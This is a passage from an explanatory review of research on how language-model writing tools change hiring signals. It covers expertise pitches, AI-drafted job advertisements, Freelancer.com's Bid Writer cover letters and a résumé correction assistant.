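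The unaided pitches were also nearly useless for judging expertise. In the illustrative case, a pitch removes half of the reader's uncertainty about expertise, but in the experiment, evaluators' judgements of unaided pitches could account for less than 1% of that uncertainty. Cowgill and colleagues note that decades of research have found employers and investors to be poor at spotting talent, so this may not be peculiar to their participants. Still, because the readers started with so little information, the experiment couldn't show them losing much.

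Evaluators rated the ChatGPT pitches slightly higher, but on average they gave the senders the same 45% chance of being experts with or without ChatGPT, so they seem to have discounted the improvement. They also said they would pay 6 to 9% more for a check, depending on the calculation, when the pitches were written with ChatGPT. This suggests that they trusted those pitches less, although the payment was hypothetical.

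### Did ChatGPT make experts and non-experts look alike?

Cowgill and colleagues estimate the covariance by comparing the difference in ratings between a sender's two versions with the sender's expertise. They get −0.012 (standard error 0.0066). Since about half the pitches came from experts, this means that ChatGPT raised non-experts' ratings by about 0.05 points more than experts', on a five-point scale. This fits a separate comparison, in which experts' lead in the ratings fell from 0.18 points to 0.13.

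The overall variance of ratings also fell by 9%. In the model, ratings become more alike because non-experts catch up with experts, but the gap between the two groups was so small that narrowing it can explain less than a tenth of the fall. The rest came from ratings converging within each group. Perhaps ChatGPT mostly improved carelessly written pitches, whether or not experts had written them. The model leaves this out because it assumes that the AI boost is unrelated to whatever else made the first version good or bad. Convergence of this kind would not make experts harder to recognise, and could make them easier to recognise by removing some noise.

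ChatGPT also changed the substance of some pitches. Cowgill and colleagues used a language model to compare each sender's two versions, and it classified about 9% of the pairs as dealing with different subjects. Pitches for education start-ups became 11 or 12 percentage points less likely to discuss education and skills when written with ChatGPT. So the effect on readers came partly from different content, and a tool that only corrected grammar might have had a different effect.

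### Senders from non-English-speaking countries

The overall covariance combines estimates of opposite sign for two groups of senders. The estimate was −0.034 for senders from English-speaking countries and +0.056 for senders from elsewhere, including France, Mexico, Poland and South Korea. In rating points, ChatGPT helped experts about 0.14 less than non-experts in the first group and about 0.22 more in the second. Both estimates are more than four standard errors from zero.

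As the model predicts, accuracy fell for senders from English-speaking countries and rose for the others. The log of the squared error rose by 0.17 for the first group and fell by about the same amount for the second, a difference of 0.34 (standard error 0.096).

Cowgill and colleagues suggest that using ChatGPT well takes enough English to ask follow-up questions and notice mistakes. A native speaker can keep asking until a pitch in an unfamiliar field sounds convincing, but someone with weaker English may manage this only in a field whose English terms they already know from work. A Polish teacher who knows the names of the main classroom software could get a credible education pitch from ChatGPT but might get only a generic one for retail.

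This experiment is some of the best evidence for the optimistic argument, but it doesn't quite fit the usual version, in which the model helps people with poor English convey what they know. ChatGPT improved ratings less for people with poor English than for other senders, and the non-experts among them seem to have gained little or nothing. Readers learned more because ChatGPT was hard to use without knowing the subject. If newer models need less guidance from the user, that benefit to readers could disappear.

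The result also rests on only 93 senders. It shows up clearly in the logarithm of the squared error, a measure that exaggerates small errors. Evaluators didn't become more certain about these senders, and their willingness to pay for checks didn't clearly fall. The gain is not established, but it is a good reason not to assume that one average effect applies to everyone.

### How far the results carry over

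Cowgill and colleagues labelled the pitches to separate the effect of ChatGPT from the effect of not knowing whether it was used. The labels let evaluators discount polish in the pitches written with ChatGPT and trust it in the others. Outside the experiment, readers rarely know who used a language model. An employer reading unlabelled letters has to apply the same discount to all of them, which would penalise people who write unaided and favour those who use a model.

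Seeing both kinds of pitches side by side may also have drawn evaluators' attention to the labels. Cowgill and colleagues checked this by using only the pitches each evaluator saw before the label first changed. In these 1,636 evaluations, uncertainty still rose with ChatGPT. The changes in squared error and willingness to pay were too imprecise to distinguish from zero, which is not surprising with a quarter of the data. In the hiring experiment alone, squared error was slightly lower with ChatGPT and uncertainty slightly higher, but both differences were within the range of chance.

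Every sender wrote as both an expert and a non-expert, so differences in writing ability between people can't distort the comparison. But this also limits the experiment, because general writing ability could not reveal who was an expert. Spence's argument, applied to cover letters, is largely about writing as evidence of general ability. The experiment shows what happens to evidence of experience in a field, and it could miss a much bigger loss of evidence about general ability.

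The experiment could also miss a loss of evidence about motivation, because its evaluators had to judge only whether someone had worked in a field. A podcast interview about the work of Cowgill and colleagues raised two points about what applicants' writing shows, and both can be right. Co-host Andrey Fradkin objected that cover letters mostly show whether an applicant took the trouble to write for that particular job. Bo Cowgill replied that applicants also use AI to describe their past work, where the wording can reflect skill.

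The stakes were also low for senders, who earned about $12 an hour. The instructions pushed non-experts to exaggerate, whereas a real applicant who does so risks being found out at the interview. In a follow-up survey, the evaluators who judged start-up pitches reported only about two and a half years of investing experience on average. Senders wrote each ChatGPT pitch after an unaided one, so some of the improvement may come from making a second attempt.

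### Newer models

No one seems to have repeated the experiment with a newer model. The closest independent test is *Labor Market Signals*, by Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues. In spring 2024, they had 137 students at two Dutch universities write cover letters for entry-level jobs at Philips, PwC, Rabobank and VodafoneZiggo. Some students could use GPT-3.5, then the best free version of ChatGPT, and the rest could not. Recruiters from the four firms graded the letters without knowing about the two groups.

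ChatGPT improved the letters by more than 0.2 standard deviations, and weaker applicants gained most, which is consistent with the negative covariance that Cowgill and colleagues found overall. But it didn't make interviews more likely. The gains were mostly in generic passages such as introductions and conclusions, while recruiters cared more about the applicant's motivation, which ChatGPT didn't convey better even when students repeatedly asked it to. Abbas Nejad and colleagues conclude that the letters became less informative because their quality varied less. This is plausible when weaker applicants gain most, but checking recruiters' judgements against known ability is a more direct test. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) found similar evidence from real hiring, where tailored letters became a weaker predictor of callbacks.

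These findings concern models that are now far out of date, and it is hard to guess which way the effects have changed since. In the interview, Cowgill suggested that AI tends to help weaker candidates more when a task has a ceiling that many people can nearly reach, because strong candidates then have little room to improve. A better model brings more people up to that ceiling, so the covariance may well have become more negative for short cover letters. For an open-ended task, such as analysing a dataset, a better model may instead help experts do more.

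The companies that sell language models also have some control over which applicants they help. Cowgill and colleagues leave this question open, and Vaccari studies it in a theoretical model. In that model, a company can profit from making its tool better for weaker applicants, because stronger applicants then buy more AI help to stay ahead.

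## Job advertisements drafted by a language model

Jobseekers have to decide from an advertisement whether a job is worth applying for. In mid-2023, an online labour market offered some of its new employers job advertisements drafted by a language model. These employers posted more jobs than other new employers but made no more hires, so jobseekers sent many more applications for the same number of hires. Vaguer wording seems to explain only a small part of this. The bigger problem was that more employers with little intention of hiring posted jobs, and jobseekers couldn't tell them from the serious ones.

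### The experiment

*More, but Worse* (Wiles and Horton, 2024) describes an experiment on a platform for remote work such as programming and graphic design. Between 7 June and 20 July 2023, the platform randomly divided 181,962 new employers into two groups of about equal size as they started their first job post. One group got the usual blank page, while the other could describe the job in a sentence or two and get a full draft from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

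Employers who were offered a draft by a language model accepted it for 75% of the posts they published. MIT Sloan's *What can happen when employers use AI to write job posts* reports that most of them made no edits. The platform also had a button that added more details to the draft, but employers used it for only 2% of posts.

One employer asked for an Excel database showing how often a search term appeared in a list of business publications. The language model's draft repeated this request almost unchanged, then listed the skills of an ideal candidate: Excel, large data sets, research, attention to detail and time management. It didn't include the search term or the publications, because the employer hadn't named them. The draft was more than twice as long as the request but gave jobseekers almost no additional information about the job.

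The figures in the March 2024 draft of the paper work out as follows for every 1,000 employers.

| Per 1,000 employers | Without the offer | With the offer |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs posted | 248 | 304 |
| Applications received | 4,051 | 5,233 |
| Hires within 14 days of posting | 48 | 48 |

Jobseekers sent about 85 applications for each hire when employers were not offered a language model's draft, and about 110 when they were. The estimate for hires rules out a rise of more than about 4%. These comparisons include employers who turned the offer down, so the effects on those who used a draft are probably larger.

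*Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency* (Wiles and Horton, 2025), the latest version of the paper, reports that employers offered a draft by a language model were 19% more likely to post a job and spent 44% less time writing the post. According to MIT Sloan, each post was 15% less likely to lead to a hire. In the March 2024 version, these figures were 20%, 40% and 18%. Neither version found an increase in total hires.

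In the latest version, jobseekers' losses per post are six times the value of the time employers saved. The earlier figures show how the ratio could be so high. If an application takes five minutes, jobseekers spent nearly 100 extra hours applying for every 1,000 employers who received the offer. The 248 employers who would have posted anyway saved about 15 hours in total. This comparison leaves out any benefit to employers who only wanted to see who was available. Wiles thinks this was the aim of some employers who posted because it had become so easy.

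### Less serious employers

Wiles and Horton give two reasons why posts became less likely to lead to a hire. Easier writing brought in employers who cared less about hiring, so a post became a weaker signal that the employer was serious. It also led some serious employers to publish a generic draft instead of describing the job carefully, so jobseekers learned less about what the work involved.

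The signal worked much as Spence's theory predicts, with employers sending it. Among employers not offered an AI draft, those who spent longer on a post usually wrote more and attracted more applicants. Wiles explains that jobseekers took a long, detailed post as a sign that the employer was serious. The AI drafts, by contrast, were all about the same length, and the posts on which employers spent the least time attracted more applicants.

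Offering employers a draft written by a language model raised the median length of a post from 56 words to 88 but barely changed the mean, because short posts got longer and very long ones got shorter. The platform had instructed the model to write about 100 words. So this part of the homogenisation came from the platform's decision, and different instructions might have preserved more of the variation in length.

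Some direct evidence also suggests that employers with the offer were less serious about hiring. They interviewed 16% fewer applicants per post and sent 8% fewer invitations to apply. The drop in invitations is the stronger evidence, because employers choose whom to invite by searching workers' profiles themselves, whereas the drop in interviews could just mean that fewer applicants were suitable.

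The average post received 5% more applications with the offer than without it, which suggests that jobseekers didn't recognise and ignore the half-hearted employers. If they had, the influx of those employers wouldn't have harmed them much.

### More generic posts

Wiles and Horton tested whether the posts had become more generic by using a language model to turn each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then measured how similar each post's embedding was to those of all the others, on a scale where 1 means identical. The average similarity was 0.753 without the offer and 0.767 with it.

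This change is bigger than it looks, because scores ranged only from 0.67 for the most unusual post to 0.81 for the most typical. The offer clearly made posts more alike, moving them on average about 6,600 places towards the typical end of a ranking of about 33,000.

It is less clear whether they became less informative. A standard opening and a list of common skills would make the Excel post more similar to others even if it kept every fact the employer provided. Jobseekers lost nothing if that employer would otherwise have posted only the original sentence, but they lost useful details if the employer would have spent eight minutes, the average without the offer, explaining which search term and which publications. Counting the concrete requirements in each post, such as named software, years of experience and deadlines, would test this more directly than measuring similarity.

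Wiles and Horton also found that posts shared slightly more of their applicants with other posts when employers had the offer. One would expect this if jobseekers found it harder to tell which jobs suited them, but Wiles and Horton note that it could simply result from the larger number of applications. The applicants were no worse by the platform's own measure, which uses their wages, ratings and work history but doesn't show whether they suited the particular job.

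Wiles and Horton's model explains how a draft can make some posts more useful and others less. It treats jobs and workers' skills as points on a line. A careful post attracts applicants whose skills lie within a distance γ of the job, and the employer can use anyone within a shorter distance m. If N applicants are spread evenly over the range, the chance that at least one of them is suitable is

1 − (1 − m/γ)ᴺ.

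A careless post attracts applicants from a range ρ times as wide as a careful one does, so m/γ becomes m/(ργ) and the chance falls. An AI draft lowers ρ but leaves it above 1, so it is better than a careless post and worse than a careful one.

Suppose each post gets 16 applications, about the average on the platform, and each applicant to a careful post has a 10% chance of being suitable. The chance of at least one suitable applicant is 81%. It falls to 42% for a careless post that draws applicants from three times the range, and to 56% for an AI draft that draws them from twice the range. An employer who would have been careless gains 14 percentage points by using the draft, and one who would have been careful loses 25. The optimistic argument can therefore be right about some employers and the pessimistic argument about others on the same platform.

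### Can the experiment separate the two causes?

The offer changed both who posted and what they wrote, so the experiment can't cleanly separate the two effects. For every 1,000 employers, the offer added 56 posts and no hires. If none of the 56 led to a hire and the other 248 led to as many hires as before, the total would still be 48, as in the table. Less serious employers could therefore explain the whole result.

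But if the extra posts were half as likely to lead to a hire as ordinary ones, they would have added about five hires. The other posts must then have lost about five, and generic wording would be a natural explanation. In the abstract of their March 2024 draft, Wiles and Horton treat harm to posts that would otherwise have led to a hire as established, but in the body they allow for either possibility.

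They have since attributed most of the missing matches to less serious employers. In their current abstract, on Wiles's *Works in Progress* page, they attribute up to a fifth to posts that were more generic and less informative. If all 304 posts had led to hires at the usual rate, there would have been about 58 hires instead of 48. By that estimate, generic wording prevented at most two hires per 1,000 employers.

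A follow-up experiment could separate the causes by having every employer write and commit to a post, then having the platform randomly publish either that post or an AI draft. Both groups would then have the same kinds of employers, so any difference in hires would come from the text.

### Employers from non-English-speaking countries

One result in the March 2024 draft seems to support the optimistic argument. Without the offer, employers from outside the main English-speaking countries received an average of 14.7 applications per post, compared with 17.8 for other employers. The offer raised the first group's average to 16.4, closing about half the gap, while the other group's average barely changed.

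The extra applications didn't produce extra hires, though the drafts may have made these posts clearer to workers who had been skipping them because they couldn't understand them. The share of these employers' posts that led to a hire fell from 13.1% to 9.6%. The share of their job offers that workers accepted also fell, from 69% to 63%, while it hardly changed for employers from English-speaking countries.

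The loss of a signal could explain the results at least as well as clearer communication could. Workers may have taken poor English in an advertisement, fairly or unfairly, as a sign that the employer would be difficult to work for. Fluent drafts would have hidden that sign until they talked to the employer. The mix of employers may also have changed, because the offer raised the share of this group who posted a job from 20% to 26.5%. Either way, a rise in applications isn't enough to show that jobseekers were better informed.

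### What happened when nearly everyone had the tool

The experiment gave drafts to some employers in a market where many others still wrote their own. In *Early insights into the labor market effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Wiles and Horton warned that studies like theirs don't show what happens when everyone uses AI. For example, jobseekers might learn to ignore length and polish and look for other signs that an employer is serious.

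The platform later gave the tool to nearly all employers, and in the latest version of their paper, Wiles and Horton report that the harm to the market persisted. This evidence is weaker than the experiment because there was no longer a random group without the tool, so the analysis relies on comparisons over time. Still, it counts against the idea that the harm would disappear as soon as jobseekers got used to AI drafts.

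### Advertisements without a vacancy

Some employers advertise jobs they don't intend to fill, often called ghost jobs. *Why is it so hard to find a job now?* (2024) uses reviews to estimate that up to 21% of job postings could be ghost jobs. One motive it mentions is making a company look as if it is growing.

There is little evidence that language models are a major cause of ghost jobs. The same study found more ghost jobs at larger firms, whereas small firms used models much more in their LinkedIn advertisements in 2023. Large firms already had staff and templates for producing advertisements, so the effort of writing probably did little to stop them from posting jobs they didn't mean to fill.

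City Journal, the magazine of the Manhattan Institute think tank, connects the apparent spread of ghost jobs to the employers with low intent in Wiles and Horton's experiment. It argues that the two are much the same to a jobseeker, since both leave applications unanswered. But an employer with low intent, unlike one posting a ghost job, may still hire if the right person applies. Even when employers were offered a draft, about 16% of posts in the experiment led to a hire within two weeks.

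Eric Thompson, a US jobseeker, is campaigning for a federal ban on ghost jobs, which are advertised but don't exist. Such a ban wouldn't cover employers who have a real job to fill but are half-hearted about hiring. City Journal instead favors the publication of verified data on how often and how quickly employers hire. This would give jobseekers direct evidence of how serious an employer is, which they once had to infer from the effort put into a post.

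### Salaried jobs

The surge in posts depended on the low publication rate among first-time employers in this market. Only 25% of those who started a post without the offer published it, so a writing tool could bring in many more. Among employers who had posted before, 92% published what they started. A company filling a salaried job has usually already approved the budget and will advertise whether or not writing is easy. Half-hearted advertisements should therefore increase less for salaried jobs, except perhaps at very small firms.

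Liang suggests that more uniform wording in advertisements could make it harder for jobseekers to tell firms and positions apart, though the LinkedIn estimates don't test this.

Some evidence from China suggests the opposite. Caixin's *How AI Is Quietly Fixing a Key Problem in China’s Labor Market* (2025) describes a study in which Peking University and the recruitment site Zhaopin examined about 100,000 job advertisements a year from 2018 to 2025. After ChatGPT's release, advertisements in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as data analysis and content creation, stated their requirements in more detail. The share of overqualified applicants in those occupations fell, even as mismatches between workers' education and their jobs worsened across the wider market.

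But the study compares occupations, not advertisements written with and without AI. The researchers say that AI also changed the work itself, making jobs more specialised and raising the skills they required. If so, employers would have had more to specify, whether or not a model wrote the advertisement. The finding shows that advertisements can become more specific while language models are spreading, but not that the models are responsible.

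Recruiters disagree about whether the tools help. Fortune (2025) quotes Steve Visconti, chief executive of the cybersecurity company Xiid, who uses AI to catch obvious points missing from job descriptions. Another interviewee, DeBettignies, asks the model why someone might not want to apply. The usual answers are that the advertisement has too many bullet points, gives no reason to work at the company, or doesn't say enough about pay and benefits. A model can evidently help identify missing facts, but the employer still has to supply them.

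### Tools that ask questions first

A tool could avoid much of the problem by asking the employer questions before it writes anything. For the Excel job, it could ask which search term to count, which publications to cover and when the work is due. Careless employers would then have to think about the job, and those unwilling to answer might give up, leaving fewer half-hearted posts.

Newer models can easily hold such a conversation, but the drafting tools don't always use this ability. Upwork, a large marketplace for freelance work, still tells employers in its 2026 guide to describe their project "in a sentence or two" and let its AI generate a draft. The employer also has to enter the skills, scope and budget, and the guide recommends explaining the deliverables and the problem to be solved. A better model may write a better draft from two sentences, but it has no access to facts about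 the job that the employer hasn't provided.

LinkedIn's Hiring Assistant is closer to an interviewer. According to Recruiting News Network, it works with recruiters in ordinary language to narrow down what they are looking for. But it uses their answers to search for candidates, and those answers don't necessarily appear in the public advertisement. A recruiter could end up with a much clearer idea of the job without the advertisement becoming any less generic.

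### Charging a fee or requiring a pay range

Wiles has suggested charging employers a small fee, perhaps 10 cents or a dollar, to use an AI drafting tool. This might deter people who aren't serious about hiring. But an employer could avoid the fee by pasting in a draft from another chatbot, so a fee for posting the job would be harder to avoid. Neither fee would make a serious employer's description more specific.

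Platforms could also sell employers a visible mark of seriousness. There is good evidence that selling such marks to workers can be effective. LaMontagne's *Can Costly Signals Fix Hiring?* describes an online labour market where workers could state for free how much time they had available. Nearly 89% claimed to be available for at least 30 hours a week, however busy they were, so employers learned very little from the claim.

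The platform then let some workers rent an "Available Now" badge for about $0.30 a week and randomly chose which employers could see it. Employers who could see the badge signed about 2.6% more contracts. The badge didn't affect search rankings, so the increase came from the information it gave employers.

Upwork already sells employers a "Featured" badge, which it says shows they are actively hiring. But the badge also makes the post more prominent, so an employer may buy it for the visibility. An experiment like the one with workers could show whether jobseekers learn anything from the badge.

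Pay-disclosure laws in several US states, starting with Colorado in 2021, require job advertisements to include a pay range. A language model can't state the correct range unless the employer provides it, so these laws add information that a generic draft would otherwise lack. Jobseekers would still learn little from a very wide range.

A pay range also doesn't show whether the employer intends to hire. In Wiles and Horton's experiment, employers had to enter budget information before they reached the job description page, and posts still became less likely to lead to a hire. Disclosure rules may help jobseekers choose between real jobs, but they probably won't keep out many employers who aren't serious about hiring.

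## Cover letters and résumés

Job applications provide the best evidence from a real market of what happens to written signals when writing takes little effort, although they aren't public text, because each one goes to a single employer. Online job platforms let researchers see the letters, whom employers chose and often how well the work went.

On Freelancer.com, an online market for short jobs, employers gave tailored letters much less weight after the site launched a tool that wrote them. By 2024, a tailored letter no longer predicted who would do the job well. When another platform offered newcomers a tool that only corrected their writing, more of them found work, and employers seemed just as satisfied. Correcting text probably reduces what employers can learn from it less than generating it does, although the studies also differ in other ways.

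### The AI Bid Writer

Employers on Freelancer.com post small jobs, such as adding a feature to a website. Workers reply with a price and a short letter. Interested employers often start a private chat, which researchers count as a callback. The site launched the AI Bid Writer on 19 April 2023, without advance notice. With one click, a worker could turn the job description and their profile into a letter, then edit it or send it as it was. Only workers on plans costing at least $8.95 a month had access, but these workers sent 85% of all bids. Employers couldn't see who had used the tool.

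The latest version of the study by Cui and colleagues, from November 2026, covers 5.8 million bids made between January and September 2023 for about 114,000 jobs in internet marketing or in PHP, a programming language for websites. After the launch, workers used the tool for 16.8% of letters. They sent more than three-quarters of those within a minute of clicking the button, so they can't have edited most of them much.

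Cui and colleagues measured tailoring by comparing the words in each letter with those in the job description, giving more weight to words that are rare elsewhere. The score is 0 if the letter and description share no important words and approaches 1 as they become more alike.

In one example, an employer wanted part of a web page to scroll sideways and suggested how to do it. A letter from the Bid Writer tool repeated the request, presented the employer's suggestion as "my solution" and scored 0.54. A stock letter promising "24/7 communication" scored 0.001. A letter from another worker, who didn't use the tool and signed off with "Plz chat now bro!", scored 0.34 even though it offered to add vertical scrolling instead. The score therefore shows whether a letter uses the vocabulary of the job, but not whether the worker understood the job.

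Using the tool raised a letter's score by about 1.3 standard deviations. Workers who had previously sent the least tailored letters benefited most from access to it, much as non-experts benefited most from ChatGPT in the pitch experiment by Cowgill and colleagues.

### How employers responded

The table shows how strongly callbacks and job offers depended on tailoring and on reputation, a score the site calculates from past work and reviews and uses to rank applicants. Each figure is the percentage-point difference in a worker's chances associated with a one-unit difference in tailoring or reputation.

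| | Before the tool | After the tool | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailoring and callbacks | 3.7 | 1.8 | −52% |
| Tailoring and job offers | 0.34 | 0.00 | about −100% |
| Reputation and callbacks | 5.9 | 7.2 | +22% |

The link between tailoring and callbacks weakened within a month of the tool's launch and stayed weaker. It fell by 70% for letters written with the tool and by 36% for the rest. Employers couldn't tell which letters were written with the tool, so workers who still tailored their own also got less credit for it. The site recorded only the use of its own tool, so some of the other letters may have been written with ChatGPT.

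The link fell by 51% for employers who had hired through the site before the launch, compared with 29% for other employers. In Spence's account, employers learn by hiring people and watching how they perform, but few employers on this site hire often enough to learn this way. Cui and colleagues suggest that employers who had read applications before the launch found it easier to notice the change.

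Before the launch, a cover letter one standard deviation more tailored was associated with a 17% higher chance of winning the job. But an average job drew about 50 bids, and callbacks depended on many other factors. Tailoring explained less than 0.03% of the variation in who received a callback, and that share fell by nearly two-thirds after the launch.

### Whether the letters told employers less

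Employers' loss of trust doesn't prove that the letters had become less informative, because employers could have been overreacting. Galdin and Silbert provide evidence on this from the same site. Their data run from January 2021 to July 2024 and cover 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250.

A language model scored the letters on nine questions, such as whether the worker seemed to understand the purpose of the job. Questions about tailoring counted double, but a letter got no credit on those questions if it was almost identical to another by the same worker.

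Before ChatGPT, a letter that scored one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances as much as cutting their price by $26. After late March 2024, the same difference in score helped only as much as a $15 cut. Scores were still rising when the data ended, so the value may have fallen further since.

Even before ChatGPT, a letter's general qualities, such as clear English, a professional tone and relevant skills, were worth only about $7 to employers. They mainly valued evidence that the applicant had thought about their particular job.

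The letters' scores varied more after ChatGPT's release, with the standard deviation rising from 3.0 to 4.6 on an 18-point scale, so homogenisation doesn't explain the fall. Employers could still see differences between letters, but those differences were less informative than before.

Cover letters used to reflect effort. Before ChatGPT, workers took about a minute and a half on average to read a job advertisement and reply, and when the same worker took longer, the letter was usually more tailored to the job. Among letters written with the site's tool, those that took longer were slightly less tailored.

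The letters also stopped predicting the quality of the work. Before ChatGPT, a hired worker whose letter scored one standard deviation higher was about 5 percentage points more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. In 2024 there was no such relationship. The 2024 estimate uses only 1,659 hires, but it is precise enough to rule out a link as strong as the earlier one.

Ratings exist only for people who got the job, which could distort the comparison. Someone hired despite a poor letter probably had other strengths, which would have made the relationship between letters and good work look weaker than it was. But employers relied more on letters before ChatGPT, so this effect would have been stronger then, and it can't easily explain why the relationship disappeared.

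AI could also have changed the work itself, for example by letting weak programmers finish jobs they once would have failed. If this were the main explanation, effort should also have become a poorer guide to success. In fact, workers who spent longer on their applications were still more likely to earn five stars, by nearly as much as before, but employers could no longer tell from the letter who had made that effort.

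### A simulated market without letters

Galdin and Silbert estimated how losing this signal affects hiring by building a model of the market before ChatGPT and then removing the letters from it. In the model, each applicant chooses a price and an amount of effort. As in Spence's theory, more able workers find the effort easier. Employers weigh the price against the ability they infer, and may hire nobody.

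The data don't include a direct measure of ability, so Galdin and Silbert infer it from workers' choices. Suppose another minute spent on a letter would raise a worker's chance of winning a job from 2% to 3%, and the job would bring a profit of $100. The extra minute is worth $1 on average. A worker who stops before that minute must find it more trouble than $1 is worth, and one who carries on must find it less trouble than that. All else equal, Galdin and Silbert treat the second worker as more able. They use similar reasoning about prices to infer the lowest payment each worker would accept.

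Galdin and Silbert then estimate how much employers value ability. One standard deviation more of it is worth about $52 to them.

The simulation keeps the same workers, jobs and preferences but removes the letters. Workers can compete only on price, and employers have to guess ability from reputation, country and how soon each worker found the advertisement. The simulation calculates the prices workers would choose and whom employers would then hire. Employers hire the top fifth of workers by ability 19% less often and the bottom fifth 14% more often.

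This happens partly because the visible characteristics are a poor substitute, accounting for only about 3% of the differences in ability. More able workers also tend to need higher pay, so they are hired less often when employers choose more by price.

These figures describe an extreme case, since employers still gave letters some weight in 2024. They also depend on the assumption that able workers find it easier to write tailored letters. A talented programmer who hates writing applications would count as weak. If there are many such people, the simulation exaggerates how much employers lose by not seeing letters.

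### Why total hiring didn't change

Cui and colleagues found that the share of jobs that led to an interview, a hire or completed work did not visibly change after the Bid Writer's launch. Workers' prices, including the winning ones, also stayed about the same.

This is compatible with the simulation because an employer who can't identify the best applicant will usually still hire someone. Suppose 100 employers each hire one person, and 60 of them choose an able worker. If the letters become useless and only 50 do, ten fewer employers get an able worker, but the count of filled jobs is still 100.

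In the simulation, the share of jobs filled barely changes, falling from 40.9% to 40.2%. Employers gain very slightly because they pay less for the weaker workers they hire. Workers as a group lose about 4% of their gains from the market, even after counting the effort they save on letters.

The two studies' findings on prices are harder to reconcile. Without letters, the average winning bid in the simulation falls by 5%, from $108 to $103, but Cui and colleagues saw no fall. One likely reason is that tailoring had lost only about half its value. If prices moved in proportion, they would have fallen by 2 or 3%, which could easily go unnoticed in the weekly averages. The two studies also cover different jobs.

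Another explanation, from Cui and colleagues, is that employers partly made up for the letters by relying on work histories. This may well be true, but steady completion rates are weak evidence for it. Many mediocre workers finish the job, so employers could have chosen worse workers without the rate changing much. A better test would compare the quality of the work, or how often employers rehired the same person, before and after the launch.

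### A tool that only corrected résumés

The strongest evidence that writing help can benefit both jobseekers and employers predates ChatGPT. In June and July 2021, van Inwegen and colleagues ran an experiment with 480,948 people joining a large online labour market. Half got a writing assistant while they filled in their profile, which served as their résumé. The assistant underlined mistakes and awkward phrases and suggested replacements, but it couldn't write paragraphs or respond to prompts.

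Among the 194,700 who completed a résumé and passed the platform's checks, those with the assistant made 5% fewer errors per word. In their first month, 3.34% of them found work, compared with 3.09% of the others, a relative increase of 8%. They didn't apply for more jobs or ask for higher pay, so the difference came from employers' decisions. Among those who found work, the workers with the assistant also earned 10% more per hour, which van Inwegen and colleagues attribute to employers choosing different workers.

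Employers were no less satisfied with workers who had the assistant. They gave them similar private ratings to the other group, bought at least as many hours of their work and were just as likely to rehire them. Van Inwegen and colleagues take this as support for the clarity view over the signalling view.

The comparison could easily have missed some disappointment among employers, though. The assistant led to only about 250 extra hires, out of roughly 3,250 hires in the group that had it. If employers had rated those 250 people a full point lower than everyone else, the group's average would have dropped by less than a tenth of a point. The result is good evidence against widespread disappointment, but weaker evidence about the people who were hired because of the assistant.

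It is also unclear why the assistant helped so much. On the same platform, each additional error was associated with a 1.4% lower chance of finding work. The résumés averaged only 70 words, so a 5% cut in errors removed less than one error from a typical résumé. By that measure, the gain should have been well under 1%. The assistant may have improved clarity in ways that an error count doesn't measure. In the published version, van Inwegen and colleagues report that the résumés also became easier to read. The true effect could also be smaller than 8%, since the data are consistent with anything from about 3% to 13%.

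### What ChatGPT did for Dutch applicants

The experiment by Abbas Nejad and colleagues, with recruiters from four large firms, is closer to ordinary graduate hiring. In it, ChatGPT improved students' letters but not their chances of an interview. It cut errors by well over a third, from about twelve per letter to fewer than eight, but it also used longer words, and the letters became harder to read on a standard index. Recruiters rated the letters' layout and clarity about the same with or without ChatGPT. In the résumé experiment, by contrast, correction reduced errors and made the text easier to read.

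Recruiters cared most about clarity and motivation when deciding whom to interview, and ChatGPT didn't clearly improve either. A program can't accurately state why someone wants to work at a particular bank unless the applicant supplies the reasons.

However, the study included only 137 students, so ChatGPT may still have affected interviews. The results are compatible with it either halving or doubling the odds that a recruiter would be keen to meet the applicant. The motivation section scored slightly higher with ChatGPT, by 0.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.25 for the introduction. These estimates are too imprecise to show that ChatGPT helped one section more than the other.

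Abbas Nejad and colleagues then showed some of the letters to 401 other recruiters. Those asked to identify the ones written with ChatGPT were right 49% of the time, no better than guessing. When recruiters knew how each letter had been written, they became more willing to interview people who had written good letters without help. They seem to have valued these letters as evidence about the applicant, but they couldn't identify them without being told.

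### Correcting text and generating it

A correction tool leaves the applicant to decide what to write. It can fix the grammar of a sentence about six years of repairing pumps, but it won't add the sentence. The Bid Writer wrote the whole reply from the advertisement, so it supplied the tailoring that employers had taken as evidence of interest and effort. Galdin and Silbert estimate that before ChatGPT, tailoring on its own was worth about $27 on Freelancer.com, while general polish and relevance were worth $7. These estimates suggest that a tool that only improves polish puts much less of the signal at risk.

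But the résumé experiment and the Freelancer.com studies differ in more than the tool. A résumé is a general profile written once, whereas a cover letter answers a particular advertisement. Only newcomers could get the résumé assistant in 2021, and employers had little reason to suspect that anyone had used one. If every applicant had used it openly, employers there might have discounted good writing too. A cleaner test would randomly give applicants in a single market a correction tool, a generator or nothing, and compare how well each group's letters predicted their work.

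The distinction also depends on how people use a tool, because the same model can correct a letter or write one from scratch. An applicant who drafts a letter about the job in clumsy English and asks ChatGPT to fix it has still had to read the advertisement.

Whether the harm lasts may depend on whether language models change the ranking of applicants' letters. Abbas Nejad and colleagues model a job market in which a language model improves weak letters more than strong ones but never changes their order. The loss to the economy peaks at 0.8% of output when about 80% of applicants use the language model, because firms can't tell whose letter has had help. The loss disappears if everyone uses it, because firms then know that every letter has been improved and can infer the original ranking.

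The evidence from Freelancer.com doesn't fit this hopeful case. With the tool, more effort no longer led to a more tailored letter, so the tool changed the order of the letters as well as improving them. An employer can't recover the ranking that letters written without the tool would have had, because those letters don't exist.

Galdin and Silbert expect language models to do more good when senders want to inform readers than when they want to persuade them. If workers could easily find jobs, they might use a model to explain which kinds of work suit them best, and employers would have good reason to believe them. But on Freelancer.com, dozens of people compete for each job, so nearly everyone wants to seem ideal for all of them. Even when both sides want a good match, a model can make the text less specific. Employers gain by describing a job clearly, yet AI drafts made some advertisements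 more generic in Wiles and Horton's experiment.

### What reliance on work history does to newcomers

If employers give letters less weight and reputation more, people without a work history stand to lose. Cui and colleagues raise this concern but didn't test what happened to newcomers. They also found this shift only in callbacks. When employers chose whom to hire, reputation mattered about as much as it had before the Bid Writer.

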